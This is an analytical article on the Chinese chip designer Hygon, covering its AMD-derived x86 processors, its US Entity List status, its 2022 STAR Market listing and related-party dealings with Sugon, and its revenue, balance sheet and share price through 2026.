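# Hygon's listing on Shanghai's STAR Market and its abandoned merger with Sugon

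## Hygon's processors, the AMD licence and the US Entity List

Hygon Information Technology is a Chinese chip designer, founded in 2014, that sells two kinds of server processor. Its general-purpose processors run the same software as Intel's and AMD's, and its accelerators, which it calls DCUs, are used for artificial intelligence and scientific computing. The company is registered in Tianjin and has its offices in Beijing. Its 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告*, lists 3,333 employees, 2,766 of them in research and development. Hygon's first processors used technology licensed from AMD in 2016. Since June 2019 the company has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars anyone from sending listed organisations items covered by US export rules without a licence. Its shares have traded since August 2022 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for science and technology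 companies. In 2025 Hygon planned to absorb its largest shareholder, the server maker Sugon, but the two companies called off the merger on 9 December that year.

### Sugon and the other owners

Sugon, whose full name is Dawning Information Industry, makes high-end computers, storage systems and data-centre equipment. It grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute, and the tie still matters. When Hygon and Sugon published their merger plan in June 2025, both boards and the institute had already approved it.

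That plan, Hygon's *海光信息技术股份有限公司换股吸收合并曙光信息产业股份有限公司并募集配套资金暨关联交易预案* (2025), lists Sugon as holding 649.9 million of Hygon's 2,324.3 million shares, or 27.96%. The same shares made up 32.10% of the company before the 2022 share offering diluted them, according to Miao and Zhang's brokers' report, *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔* (2022).

Hygon says it has no controlling shareholder and no "actual controller". In Chinese company law, a controlling shareholder owns more than half of the shares or has enough votes to decide what the shareholders' meeting does. An actual controller is anyone who can direct the company in practice, through shares, contracts or some other arrangement. The sizes of the shareholdings support Hygon's first claim. Three investment companies belonging to the city of Chengdu together own 17.0%, and they agreed to vote together for the first three years after the listing. A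 Tianjin partnership, Haifu Tianding, owns 10.8%, and a Chengdu partnership, Lanhai Qingzhou, owns 6.1%, so these holders can together outvote Sugon.

This does not make Hygon a private company in the ordinary sense, because Chinese state bodies hold much of its stock, and a 28% shareholder can have considerable influence without control when the other holdings are dispersed. Hygon's *关于海光信息技术股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的第二轮审核问询函之回复报告* (2022) shows that the Shanghai exchange's second round of questions before the listing began with the topic of the actual controller, so the exchange evidently wanted more information about it.

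### Why x86, and what the DCU is for

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. A compiler turns a program into a sequence of these commands, which runs only on processors that recognise them. Intel and AMD processors share the x86 instruction set, and most server software is available in x86 form. A bank that buys an x86 server can therefore move its databases and applications across unchanged. If it buys a server with a different instruction set, such as ARM, someone has to recompile and retest everything, which may be impossible for old programs whose source code the bank never had.

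Hygon says its processors can run several million existing x86 programs. It describes a flywheel effect, in which users choose hardware for its applications and developers write for the hardware with the most users. A Chinese newcomer with a good processor but an unfamiliar instruction set would start without this advantage. But Intel and AMD hold the patents on x86, so a newcomer that wants to use it needs the cooperation of one of them.

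Hygon's DCU is a coprocessor that works alongside the CPU, or central processing unit. The CPU has a modest number of powerful cores and handles work with many branching decisions, such as running the operating system, scheduling tasks and answering requests. Hygon builds the DCU like a general-purpose graphics processor, with many simple units that perform the same operation on different data at once. During language model training, the CPU reads text from storage, arranges it in batches and sends them to the DCU, which does the large matrix multiplications that make up nearly all of the computation.

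Here too, Hygon offers compatibility with an American standard. Most AI software is written for CUDA, the programming platform of the US chip company Nvidia. Hygon supplies its own toolkit, DTK, which it describes as a counterpart to CUDA and says makes moving existing programs much cheaper.

### The AMD deal of 2016

The terms appear in AMD's *10-K* for 2018, its annual report to US investors. In February 2016, AMD and Hygon, then named Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), formed a joint venture made up of two companies. AMD took a majority stake in the first and a minority stake in the second, and contributed patents instead of cash for both stakes. Hygon committed to providing the venture's initial and later funding, while AMD had no obligation to put in money.

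In the same month AMD licensed intellectual property to the venture for about $293 million, payable over several years as the work met agreed milestones. AMD also expected a royalty on every product developed from it, and its engineers provided technical support. A second agreement, on development and intellectual property, followed in March 2017 and also carried royalties.

AMD booked $88 million from the first licence in 2016 and $52 million in 2017. In 2018 it booked $86 million under the second agreement, after completing all its technical milestones. It booked a further $60 million from the first licence in the first quarter of 2019, according to AMD's *10-Q* (2019). By the end of March 2019, twelve weeks before the US government acted, AMD had recorded $200 million of the first licence's $293 million, plus the $86 million from the second agreement. The income was useful to AMD, which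 had lost $498 million in 2016.

AMD gives no reason in its accounts for the two-company structure. The usual explanation is that AMD uses Intel's x86 patents under a cross-licence that extends to companies in which AMD has the majority, so the company working on the x86 core had to be majority-owned by AMD, on paper. A second company, majority-owned by Hygon, could then design complete chips around that core and sell them in China as a domestic product.

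In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control office, described Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit as majority-owned by Hygon and said Hygon had a substantial share in Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics. According to Hygon's report for 2025, Microelectronics designs processor cores, and Integrated Circuit designs and sells processors. Integrated Circuit earned nearly all of the two companies' combined profit in 2025, making 3.66 billion yuan on revenue of 11.7 billion, while Microelectronics made 28 million on 4.4 billion.

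AMD owned a majority of the core-design company but concluded that it could not, on its own, direct sales, manufacturing or product development at either company. It therefore kept both out of its consolidated accounts. Hygon now reports both as subsidiaries.

AMD does not name the design it licensed in its filings. Engineers generally identify the core in Hygon's first processors as the original Zen, which AMD brought to servers in mid-2017. The timing in AMD's accounts is consistent with this, since AMD's continuing part in product development under the first licence ended with the second quarter of 2017.

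### The Entity List decision of June 2019

On 21 June 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding five Chinese organisations to the Entity List, effective 24 June. Three were Hygon companies: the parent, which is spelled "Higon" in the rule, and the two joint-venture companies in Chengdu. The other two were Sugon, which was also listed under nine other names, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military. Bloomberg News' *U.S. adds Chinese technology companies to export blacklist* (2019) described Hygon as AMD's Chinese affiliate.

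In explaining the listings, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the National University of Defense Technology were leading China's effort to build exascale supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion operations a second. It added that Sugon had publicly acknowledged "a variety of military end uses and end users" for its computers. The case against Hygon was weaker and rested almost entirely on its ties to Sugon. The bureau did not allege any military sales by Hygon, but it described Sugon as Hygon's "majority owner" and concluded that Hygon and the two Chengdu companies posed a significant risk of acting against US interests.

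The word "majority" is hard to defend. Sugon owned less than a third of Hygon before the 2022 offering, and the bureau cited no figure. But the legal test is loose. It requires reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is or may become involved in such activities, and a large minority stake held by a military supplier might well have met it.

Anyone who wants to export, re-export or transfer an item covered by US export rules to a company on the Entity List must first get a licence. For these five, the requirement covers every such item, no exceptions apply, and officials start from a presumption of refusal, so a listing is nearly as severe in practice as the word "blacklist" suggests. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *United States Continues to Tighten Restrictions on Chinese Tech Companies* (2019) that the requirement also binds sellers outside the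 United States. "Items" include software and technical know-how as well as goods, so an AMD engineer could no longer help Hygon with a design problem without a licence. The rule applies only to future transfers, so it did not dissolve the joint venture or cancel rights that AMD had already granted.

The Entity List restrictions also left a gap in manufacturing. Hygon designs its chips and pays other firms to make and package them, and a chip made in Asia to a Chinese design could fall outside US export rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department closed much of that gap for 28 companies already on the list, including Sugon, Hygon and the two Chengdu companies. A chip made abroad for any of them with American software or equipment now counts as an American item. Since every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea needs a US licence to supply Hygon.

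Hygon does not name its manufacturers. In the 2025 report it identifies its five largest suppliers only by number, and warns that its presence on the Entity List could lead hard-to-replace suppliers to stop doing business with it. It also says that it has set up a fully Chinese supply chain for packaging, the step in which finished silicon is mounted on a substrate, but does not say the same about the silicon. Hygon was still on the Entity List when it published the report in 2026.

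### What Hygon has built since

According to Hygon's listing announcement, carried by China Securities Journal (2022), AMD provided the licence and technical support but ended its services after the Entity List decision, and Hygon developed the later products by itself. Hygon said that it had kept to the licence agreement and that nothing had so far prevented it from using the licensed technology. By the end of 2021 it was selling two generations of CPU and one of DCU. In its annual report for 2020, AMD still referred to its equity in the venture's two companies and to the royalties it expected.

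Hygon got its instruction set, its first core design and the right to keep using both from AMD. It claims to have developed most of the improvements between processor generations itself: better prediction of which way a program will branch, larger caches, new instructions for AI, and the microcode, the internal programs that translate complex instructions into simple steps. It has also added hardware for China's national encryption standards. At the end of 2025 it held 1,101 invention patents.

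Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone with a Hygon server can find out which instructions the processor accepts, measure its caches, time its operations and test whether its encryption unit works. Finding out how much of the original core remains beneath the changes would require the design files, and Hygon withholds some information even from its annual report on grounds of commercial harm. Patents show that a patent office accepted certain inventions, but not how much of a given chip is new.

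The report's glossary contains hints of continuity with AMD's designs. It includes "Data Fabric", "Unified Memory Controller" and "3D V-Cache", which are AMD's names for parts of its own processors. The shared names do not prove that the circuits are shared, since engineers trained on one design tend to keep its vocabulary. Miao and Zhang describe independent development on the basis of an early AMD licence, which is probably about right if "independent" means without AMD's help rather than from scratch.

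### The present products

Hygon's 3000 series CPUs are for workstations and industrial equipment, the 5000 series is for ordinary servers, and the 7000 series is for the most demanding servers. Its DCUs form the 8000 series. The CPUs now on sale are from the C86-4G generation.

In June 2026 Hygon presented the leading chip of its next generation, C86-5G (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*). The chip has 128 cores, each of which can run four threads at once, for a total of 512. It supports AVX-512, x86 instructions that process many numbers at once, and has further instructions for the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Hygon says the chip does over 15% more work per clock cycle and compares it with Intel's Xeon 6 line. The company also claims 10 teraflops, or ten trillion double-precision calculations a second.

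All of these performance figures come from Hygon and have not been accompanied by independent tests. The 10 teraflops looks like a theoretical maximum. Hygon gives 32 double-precision operations per cycle, presumably for each core, and at that rate 128 cores running at about 2.4 GHz would reach about 10 teraflops. Real programs seldom keep every unit busy, so they will run slower, though only measurement can show by how much. It is also unclear how far along the chip is. Hygon describes it as in mass production in a promotional image, while Mujtaba writes that it is under development.

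Hygon showed new data-centre accelerators at the same presentation. It says its existing DCUs handle every numerical precision from those used in scientific computing down to the lower ones used in AI, carry high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and run 365 mainstream AI models. The last figure measures compatibility, not speed. In September 2025 Hygon also published HSL, the protocol its CPUs use to exchange data with accelerators, so that other Chinese chipmakers can attach their own products directly to a Hygon processor.

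## The August 2022 listing on the STAR Market

The Shanghai Stock Exchange opened the STAR Market in 2019 so that Chinese technology companies, including young ones that were not yet profitable, could raise money at home. On Shanghai's main board at the time, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) judged whether a company deserved to list. A STAR Market company instead applies to the exchange, whose staff send it rounds of written questions and publish the replies. A committee of the exchange then votes on the application, and the CSRC registers the offering if it has no objection. The exchange is meant to check that the company has disclosed enough, while investors decide what the company is worth.

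Hygon completed the listing process in just under a year. Its board approved the offering on 27 August 2021, and its shareholders did so on 11 September. On 18 October the board changed the list of projects the offering would fund. The exchange's committee approved the application on 16 March 2022, according to the offering notice in China Securities Journal, less than two weeks after Hygon replied to the second round of questions. The commission registered the offering on 9 May, and trading began on 12 August.

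### A company with one profitable year

Hygon used the second of the STAR Market's listing standards, which does not require a profit. It requires an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years. Hygon easily met all three requirements. Its revenue in 2021 was 2.31 billion yuan, and it spent 3.54 billion yuan on research over three years, or 95% of its revenue for that period.

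When its shareholders approved the listing, Hygon had never made an annual profit. It lost 83 million yuan in 2019, 39 million in 2020 and a further 42 million in the first half of 2021. A strong second half gave it a profit of 327 million for 2021, so it had one profitable year by the time the committee voted.

That profit depended on an accounting choice, which the exchange questioned. In 2021 Hygon capitalised 840 million yuan, or 53%, of its research spending, recording it as an asset to be charged against profit over later years. That year's charge for earlier work was only 257 million yuan. Hygon told the exchange that Intel and AMD, under different accounting rules, count all such spending as a cost immediately. If Hygon had done the same, its 2021 costs would have been about 580 million yuan higher, and it would almost certainly have reported another loss.

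Hygon gave way on a related point. It had recorded the yearly charge for its own technology as a research expense, which raised its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the chips. It moved the charge into the cost of sales, which lowered the margin from 70% to 37% for 2019 and from 67% to 56% for 2021 but left profit unchanged.

### The price and the proceeds

Hygon sold 300 million new shares at 36 yuan each, after earlier allowing for up to 506 million. No existing holder sold shares. The sale raised 10.8 billion yuan, or 10.58 billion after fees. Hygon had originally sought about 9.15 billion for four projects, according to the brokers Yan, Liu and colleagues (2022), so the net proceeds were about 1.4 billion more than it had sought.

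The price valued Hygon at 83.7 billion yuan, or 315 times its 2021 profit excluding one-off items. The industry average was 28. Three profitable Chinese chip companies that Hygon listed as closer comparisons averaged 118, and the highest of them, the processor designer Loongson, was at 200. Hygon's profit was growing quickly, so the multiple was lower on more recent earnings. The company earned 436 million yuan on the same measure in the first half of 2022, and doubling that to estimate a full year gives a multiple of about 96.

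Public demand for the shares was high, and about one application in 1,700 succeeded in the lottery. Hygon had set aside 29% of the offering for selected investors. These included China's national social security fund; the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which invested about 600 million yuan; and a scheme through which 141 Hygon employees invested 321 million yuan.

The shares closed their first day at 60.10 yuan, 67% above the issue price, after reaching 73.80 yuan. Chen and Liu (2022), brokers at Kaiyuan Securities, put the company's market value that day at 139.7 billion yuan. But only 8.6% of the shares were free to trade, and the STAR Market sets no limit on price movements in a stock's first five days. A first-day price based on trading in so few shares is a poor guide to the value of the whole company.

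The four projects were a new generation of CPUs, a new generation of DCUs, a research centre for advanced processor technology, and a reserve fund for future development. Hygon placed the proceeds in dedicated accounts at three banks, under supervision agreements with the banks and its underwriter, CITIC Securities. It has since released newer CPUs and DCUs, consistent with the first two projects, but it is unclear from the products alone how much of their cost the offering covered, because Hygon was also earning money by then. For 2025 Hygon planned dividends of 557 million yuan, more than its profit in the year before it listed.

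### AMD and the American restrictions

Hygon told investors that losing the right to use AMD's technology would threaten the whole business. It also disclosed a less well-known term of the licence, which allows AMD to use whatever Hygon derives from the licensed technology. Hygon thought AMD was very unlikely to do so because it had since moved on to newer designs. That is plausible, but Hygon was also in effect admitting that its own work was based on an older AMD design.

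The questions about dealings with related parties, which included AMD, led to the disclosure of what Hygon paid to use the licence. Hygon owed AMD 5% of sales on products using one part of the technology, and 5% or 9% on those using the other. The payments kept rising long after AMD had stopped helping Hygon, from 8 million yuan in 2019 to 50 million in 2020 and 110 million in 2021. In December 2019 Hygon asked for a lower licence fee because it had had to work out part of the technology by itself, and AMD reduced the fee by about $2 million.

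Hygon's first processor was evidently close enough to AMD's own to use the same packaging substrates. In mid-2020 AMD had substrates left over from a product it was replacing, and Hygon bought 120,000 of them during a shortage, at an average of $47 each. Hygon told the exchange that its first processor could use them because it had kept AMD's substrate design.

Hygon's warnings about the Entity List were more specific than its reassurances. Some suppliers of electronic design automation, the software needed to design modern chips, had not renewed their contracts. Hygon said that replacing them would add costs, and that worsening relations between China and the United States could also affect the factories that made its chips.

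### Who was buying the chips

Hygon's five largest customers accounted for 91% of its revenue in 2021, and most of that came from a single related party. In its reply to the exchange, Hygon hid the names of its main customers behind letters. Two of them matter here:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon's revenue (million yuan) | 379 | 1,022 | 2,310 |
| Sales to Company D | 212 | 0 | 0 |
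| Sales to Company A | 119 | 571 | 1,524 |
| Share of the five largest customers | 99% | 92% | 91% |

Company D is almost certainly Sugon. Hygon describes it as a related server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019, and no other company fits. Company A appears to be Zhongke Kekong, another server maker, because Hygon uses that name once in its passage on Company A's prices. Sugon sold its 30% stake in Zhongke Kekong in June 2019, the month of the Entity List decision. Zhongke Kekong's chairman, Nie Hua, was a Sugon director until March 2019 and controls Haifu Tianding, Hygon's second-largest single shareholder.

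If these identifications are right, Hygon's direct sales to Sugon stopped in 2019, and sales to a company run by one of Sugon's former directors more than replaced them. Hygon says it moved the development of test boards from Company D to Company A because of the Entity List, but it does not say why the chip sales moved too.

The exchange asked whether the prices were fair. Hygon replied that it used one price list for all customers, with larger discounts for larger orders, and that Company A paid the same as any other customer of its size. This is a good answer for most of the sales, since the list can be compared with the invoices. But Company A made about 480 million yuan of its 2021 purchases at individually negotiated prices, half for CPUs made for liquid-cooled servers and half for DCUs.

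Hygon's AI business began in 2021 with its first DCU sales. Company A bought 14,000 of the chips at about 19,300 yuan each. No other customer had yet adapted its machines to the chip, so there was no outside price for comparison. Hygon instead cited Nvidia's A100 at about 50,000 yuan and AMD's MI100 at about 32,000, and said that its own chip was slightly behind them on some measures. Hygon's price was 40% to 60% lower, which suggests that the gap was wider than Hygon said, or that buyers wanted a large discount for unfamiliar software.

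At the end of January 2022 Hygon had orders worth about 2.1 billion yuan, 60% of them from related parties, so the dependence was not about to end. Hygon also had financial ties to Company D beyond sales. Under a project agreement the two signed in December 2018, Hygon had received 1.88 billion yuan by the end of 2021, equal to more than half of its research spending over the three years. Hygon disguises the project's name and does not say where the money came from.

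### Whether Sugon was in charge

The exchange questioned Hygon hardest about who controlled it. Before the offering, Sugon held 32.1% of Hygon, Haifu Tianding 12.4%, Lanhai Qingzhou 7.0% and CAS Holdings, the investment company of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, 3.0%, for a total of 54.5%. The academy is the parent of the institute that controls Sugon. Former Sugon employees ran both Haifu Tianding and Lanhai Qingzhou, the partnership through which Hygon's staff own shares. If the four were one group, Hygon had a controlling shareholder after all.

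Hygon answered that they were not. It said the academy leaves each institute to manage its own companies, so CAS Holdings and Sugon answer to different people. The former Sugon employees had resigned voluntarily, and only 29 of Hygon's 1,143 staff had come from Sugon. Sugon nominated one of the eleven directors, while the Chengdu investors nominated two.

Hygon also gave a commercial reason, which is probably its best argument. Its customers include Inspur, Lenovo and H3C, which compete with Sugon in servers. They would hesitate to depend on a processor supplier controlled by their rival, so taking control of Hygon could have hurt Sugon.

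Other parts of the defence are weaker. The 29 former Sugon employees included the general manager and the finance chief, so a headcount understates their influence. Li Jun, Sugon's president and its nominee on Hygon's board, was a core investor in Haifu Tianding. Hygon offered its voting record as evidence of independence, but in 17 shareholders' meetings from 2019 to 2021 nobody voted against anything. The only sign of disagreement came in January 2021, when CAS Holdings abstained on whether one of its own executives could serve as a director. One would expect unanimous votes from independent investors in a company that is doing well, but also from a group acting together.

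CITIC Securities and Hygon's lawyers reviewed and endorsed the answers. CITIC had its own interest in Hygon, since its investment arm owned 1.5% of the company and had nominated one of its three supervisors. Hygon said that CITIC had carried out the required conflict-of-interest review, and cited other listings in which the sponsor's affiliates held shares. On the evidence it gave, Hygon made a fair case that Sugon could not simply give it orders, but a much weaker case that the shareholders around Sugon would ever oppose Sugon.

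### Promises and lock-ups

To back up the claim, shareholders with more than 5%, counting linked holders together, promised not to seek control for 36 months after the listing. Sugon, CAS Holdings, the two partnerships and two smaller funds also promised not to make any new voting agreements with other shareholders for 60 months, until August 2027.

The three Chengdu companies already acted together openly, as CAS Holdings and Guoke Ruihua, one of the two smaller funds, had since February 2022. In early 2018 the Chengdu companies were together the largest shareholder, with 37.8%. Sugon overtook them that December by buying 10.9% of Hygon from them at a public sale, and promised not to sell or pledge those shares for 15 years.

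Sugon, the Chengdu companies, Haifu Tianding and Lanhai Qingzhou had to keep all the shares they held before the offering for 36 months, until August 2025. Those shares made up 62% of the company after the offering. For the next two years, none of these shareholders except Lanhai Qingzhou may sell below the issue price or sell more than half of its holding in a year. The other early investors had to wait 12 months to sell, as did the strategic investors in the offering, except CITIC's investment arm, which had to wait 24. A lottery picked a tenth of the accounts through which funds and other institutions bought shares, and those accounts had to keep their shares for six months.

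The long lock-ups kept Hygon's ownership almost unchanged for three years. They had two months left when Hygon published its plan to absorb Sugon in June 2025.

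## Revenue growth as a domestic supplier of AI computing, 2022 to 2026

Hygon's revenue was 14.38 billion yuan in 2025, more than six times the figure for 2021, the year before it listed. Profit rose nearly eightfold over the same period. Revenue more than doubled in 2022 but rose only 17% in 2023, before growth sped up again.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 5.13 | 6.01 | 9.16 | 14.38 |
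| Growth on the year before | 122% | 17% | 52% | 57% |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.93 | 2.54 |
| Gross margin | 52% | 60% | 64% | 58% |
| Research spending (billion yuan) | 2.07 | 2.81 | 3.45 | 4.57 |

Net profit here means profit belonging to Hygon's shareholders. Outside shareholders' share of the profit from Hygon's subsidiaries was another 1.07 billion yuan in 2025, about 30% of the group's total profit. Much of that probably belongs to AMD, if AMD still has its minority stake in Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit.

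Capitalising research spending produced Hygon's 2021 profit, but this matters much less now because the company capitalised only 9% of that spending in 2025. Its intangible assets shrank by about a billion yuan that year, so the yearly charge for research capitalised earlier is probably larger than the amount newly capitalised, and the earlier choice now reduces profit.

Profit grew more slowly than revenue in 2025 because costs rose faster. The cost of materials more than doubled, and packaging and testing cost 45% more. Hygon blames the increases on higher prices for materials, including memory, and a shortage of capacity at the factories that package and test its chips. Its selling expenses also rose, from 176 million yuan to 633 million, after it hired more sales staff and paid for more promotion.

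### The first nine months of 2026

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 4.03 | 5.07 | 5.86 | 14.95 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 68% | 65% | 45% | 58% |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | 0.69 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 2.85 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 36% | 60% | 38% | 45% |

By the end of September, Hygon had sold more than in the whole of 2025, according to its unaudited third-quarter report (2026). But growth slowed in the third quarter, and profit fell 5.7% from the second. Heavy research spending held profit back, according to CFi.CN's summary of brokers' notes, *海光信息双芯放量叠加AI推理爆发 保供能力成核心驱动力* (2026). Hygon spent 1.82 billion yuan on research in the quarter, or 31% of revenue. Falling prices were not the reason for the weaker quarter, since the gross margin rose by almost four points to 58.7%, according to the same summary.

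Share awards to staff also cut nine-month profit by about 740 million yuan, compared with 66 million a year earlier. Hygon publishes a second profit figure that excludes these awards, and it rose 77%. That figure is a fair guide to how the chip business is doing, but it overstates what shareholders earn because the awards are a form of staff pay.

### What drove the sales

Hygon attributes its growth in 2026 to the expansion of AI and to the replacement of foreign chips, which it says is now driven by the market rather than by policy. There is good reason to doubt the claim about the market. Hygon's list of the main users of its DCUs puts the national tax and customs administrations, local governments, state-owned banks and the three big telecoms operators ahead of internet companies. The groups listed first may well like the product, but policy also influences what they buy. In early 2026,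 eight Chinese ministries and agencies set a target of a secure domestic supply of key AI technology by 2027.

State and corporate buyers have moved towards Chinese processors. In a column on Hygon, Ren Tianqin writes that domestic designs made up 43.6% of China's server CPU market in the first quarter of 2026, led by Hygon with 15.2%. Ren also writes that Hygon won orders in very large tenders by telecoms companies and banks. The column gives no source for the market shares, so they are rough at best.

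AI data centres are the other large source of demand. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by Hygon, the Chinese market for servers with accelerators grew 134% in 2024, to $22.1 billion, and more than doubled again in the first half of 2025. Nvidia would normally have taken most of this business, but the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. Ren, citing IDC, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 34% in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28%. Chinese suppliers have been able to take business that Nvidia lost, but much of it has evidently gone to Huawei.

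### How much of the revenue comes from AI

Hygon's annual report combines CPU and DCU sales in a single product line, "high-end processors", which had revenue of 14.36 billion yuan in 2025. The accounts therefore contain almost no information about the size, growth or profitability of the AI business, although Hygon and its investors often discuss it.

Hygon must know roughly how its revenue divides between its two types of processor, and could presumably publish the split. It explains in the notes to its audited accounts that it tests its technology for loss of value in two groups, one for each type, because these are the smallest groups of assets that bring in cash independently. That test may require an estimate of each group's future cash flow.

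The last usable sales figure is from 2021, when DCU sales to Hygon's main customer brought in roughly a tenth of revenue. The share could be far higher now. More recent figures, for research spending, suggest that Hygon's main business is CPUs. Of the 4.09 billion yuan it spent in 2025 on its main continuing projects, 70% went to CPUs, 17% to DCUs and the rest to technology for both. The split excludes a DCU project that ended during the year, and research spending can run well ahead of or behind sales.

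Even if Hygon reported its CPU revenue separately, that would not fully show how much of its revenue comes from AI, because AI servers need CPUs too. Hygon argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and call on other software, will need more CPU capacity to coordinate the work, which would make some of its CPU revenue AI revenue as well.

### Customers and sales to Sugon

Hygon's five largest customers accounted for 90% of its sales in 2025, almost the same share as in 2021. One related party bought chips worth 8.15 billion yuan, or 57% of total sales, and the next largest customer accounted for 14%. Hygon attributes the jump in the related party's purchases to the needs of a "special project".

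The list identifies customers only by rank, so it doesn't show how much Hygon sold to Sugon. The most likely candidates for the largest customer are Sugon and Zhongke Kekong, the server maker that appears to have replaced Sugon as Hygon's main customer after 2019. The 8.15 billion is more than five times what Hygon's largest customer spent in 2021, though it may cover several companies because Hygon counts customers under common control as one.

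This creates two risks for other shareholders. If the special project ends, more than half of Hygon's sales are at risk. And because the buyer is a related party, even a small change in the price it pays would shift a lot of profit between it and Hygon. Hygon's shareholders approved two increases in the expected volume of related-party dealings in 2025, so they knew it was growing. Two of Hygon's five largest suppliers are also related parties, and they provided 15% of its purchases.

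### Stockpiling or fewer orders

The balance sheet in the third-quarter report worried some investors more than the profit figures reassured them. The most striking change was in contract liabilities, the money customers have paid for goods they have not yet received.

| Billion yuan | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract liabilities | 2.02 | 0.01 |
| Inventory | 6.41 | 8.92 |
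| Payments in advance to suppliers | 2.89 | 5.88 |
| Money owed by customers | 4.03 | 6.03 |
| Short-term and long-term loans | 3.95 | 6.12 |

Hygon's contract liabilities fell by more than 99%, to 12 million yuan. Over the same nine months, its operations used 2.44 billion yuan of cash, after bringing in 2.25 billion a year earlier. Zhang Yaqi (2026), in *海光信息Q3营收同比增长45.46%，AI驱动高端芯片需求持续攀升*, attributes most of the change to payments for goods and services, which nearly doubled to 12.5 billion yuan.

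Hygon says it was stockpiling to guarantee deliveries and take advantage of demand. This is believable, because a company on the Entity List with few suppliers, some of them hard to replace, has good reason to buy early. Hygon normally plans production about six months ahead and keeps wafers and other materials in stock. Brokers covering Hygon also see the cash outflow as a sign of expansion.

Hygon's inventory has kept pace with sales, which makes its size less alarming. At the rate Hygon was using up stock in 2026, 8.9 billion yuan would last about a year, and the same was true of the smaller stock at the end of 2025. Advance payments to suppliers have grown faster, from less than six months' worth of chips, measured at cost, to about eight months' worth. This looks like an attempt to reserve scarce manufacturing capacity, though Hygon does not say which suppliers received the money.

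The comparison with 2025 is also a little unfair, because all of that year's operating cash inflow came in the first quarter, when operations brought in 2.5 billion yuan. Over the next three quarters, even before the stockpiling of 2026, Hygon's operations used slightly more cash than they produced.

At a results meeting on 22 October, Hygon's general manager, Sha Chaoqun, responded to the question of why customers had stopped paying in advance by saying that prepayment was never the company's usual practice. Sha said some customers had paid early for particular projects, and Hygon had since delivered the goods and recorded the payments as revenue. Sha added that the company had ample orders, but the published account of the answer gives no figure. An updated order figure, like the one Hygon gave when it was seeking its listing, would settle most of the argument.

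Without one, the pessimistic reading remains possible, which is that a few big projects filled the order book in 2025, Hygon has now delivered them, and nothing of the same size has followed. The slower growth in the third quarter fits this account. So does the 49% rise in money owed by customers over nine months, since quarterly revenue was only 20% higher than at the end of 2025. On the whole, customers who used to pay early are now paying later.

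Stockpiling better explains the cash outflow. Hygon borrowed money and doubled its payments to suppliers, which its managers would hardly have done if they expected sales to fall. But this shows only what they expect, and they could be wrong. Chips lose value quickly when a better generation appears, and Hygon warns that unsold stock could lead to write-downs. It had 7.7 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, so it can afford a mistake for some time.

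### The fall in the shares

Hygon's shares began 2026 at about 226 yuan and reached 395.17 yuan on 10 July. By 16 October they had fallen 51% to 192.54 yuan, according to Huang (2026) in *最高8亿元！A股高端芯片龙头海光信息董事长提议回购，股价较年内高点“腰斩”*. The shares kept falling despite strong half-year results in August.

Hygon's share price fell mostly for reasons outside the company. Ge (2026), in *China AI Chip Stocks Slide Despite Surging Earnings*, attributes the fall to fears that an AI bubble was bursting and that spending on AI infrastructure would not pay off. Shares in makers of optical modules and memory also fell. Hygon's shares were also expensive. At the July high the market valued the company at about 920 billion yuan, or some 290 times its profit for the year to June. On 27 October, at 187 yuan a share, the multiple was still about 127. Shares valued this highly can halve without any bad news from the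 company, because most of their value depends on profits that investors expect many years later.

Li Jun, who became Hygon's chairman in late September and also chairs Sugon, responded by proposing share buybacks at both companies. Hygon would spend between 500 million and 800 million yuan and set aside the shares for staff. It published the formal plan on 4 November with a maximum price of 318.52 yuan a share, as East Money reported in *市值4300亿元算力龙头出手！海光信息拟最高8亿元回购股份，用于员工持股计划或股权激励* (2026). The buyback is mainly a gesture of confidence, since the maximum sum is less than 0.2% of Hygon's market value, too little to support the price for long. It will also do little to increase the remaining shareholders' stake, because Hygon will cancel only the shares it has not given to staff within three years.

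Shares in Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI accelerators, fell by a similar proportion despite better results. Its nine-month revenue rose 107% to about 9.5 billion yuan and its profit rose 132% to about 3.7 billion yuan, according to Ge. Cambricon earned more profit than Hygon on less than two-thirds of the revenue, partly because some of Hygon's profit belongs to outside owners of its subsidiaries. Cambricon probably grew faster because it concentrates on AI chips, while Hygon also has a large CPU business that is unlikely to double in a year.

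### What export controls did to demand and supply

Many investors believe that American export controls created Hygon's market, which is partly true. The Entity List made it hard for companies such as Sugon to buy American processors, and later restrictions on Nvidia left buyers of AI chips looking for alternatives. In a small sign of the same pressure, two server makers joined Hygon's five largest customers in 2025 after switching from distributors to buying directly. In its accounts, Hygon attributes the switch partly to the "external environment", a phrase it uses elsewhere in the same report for geopolitics and the Entity List.

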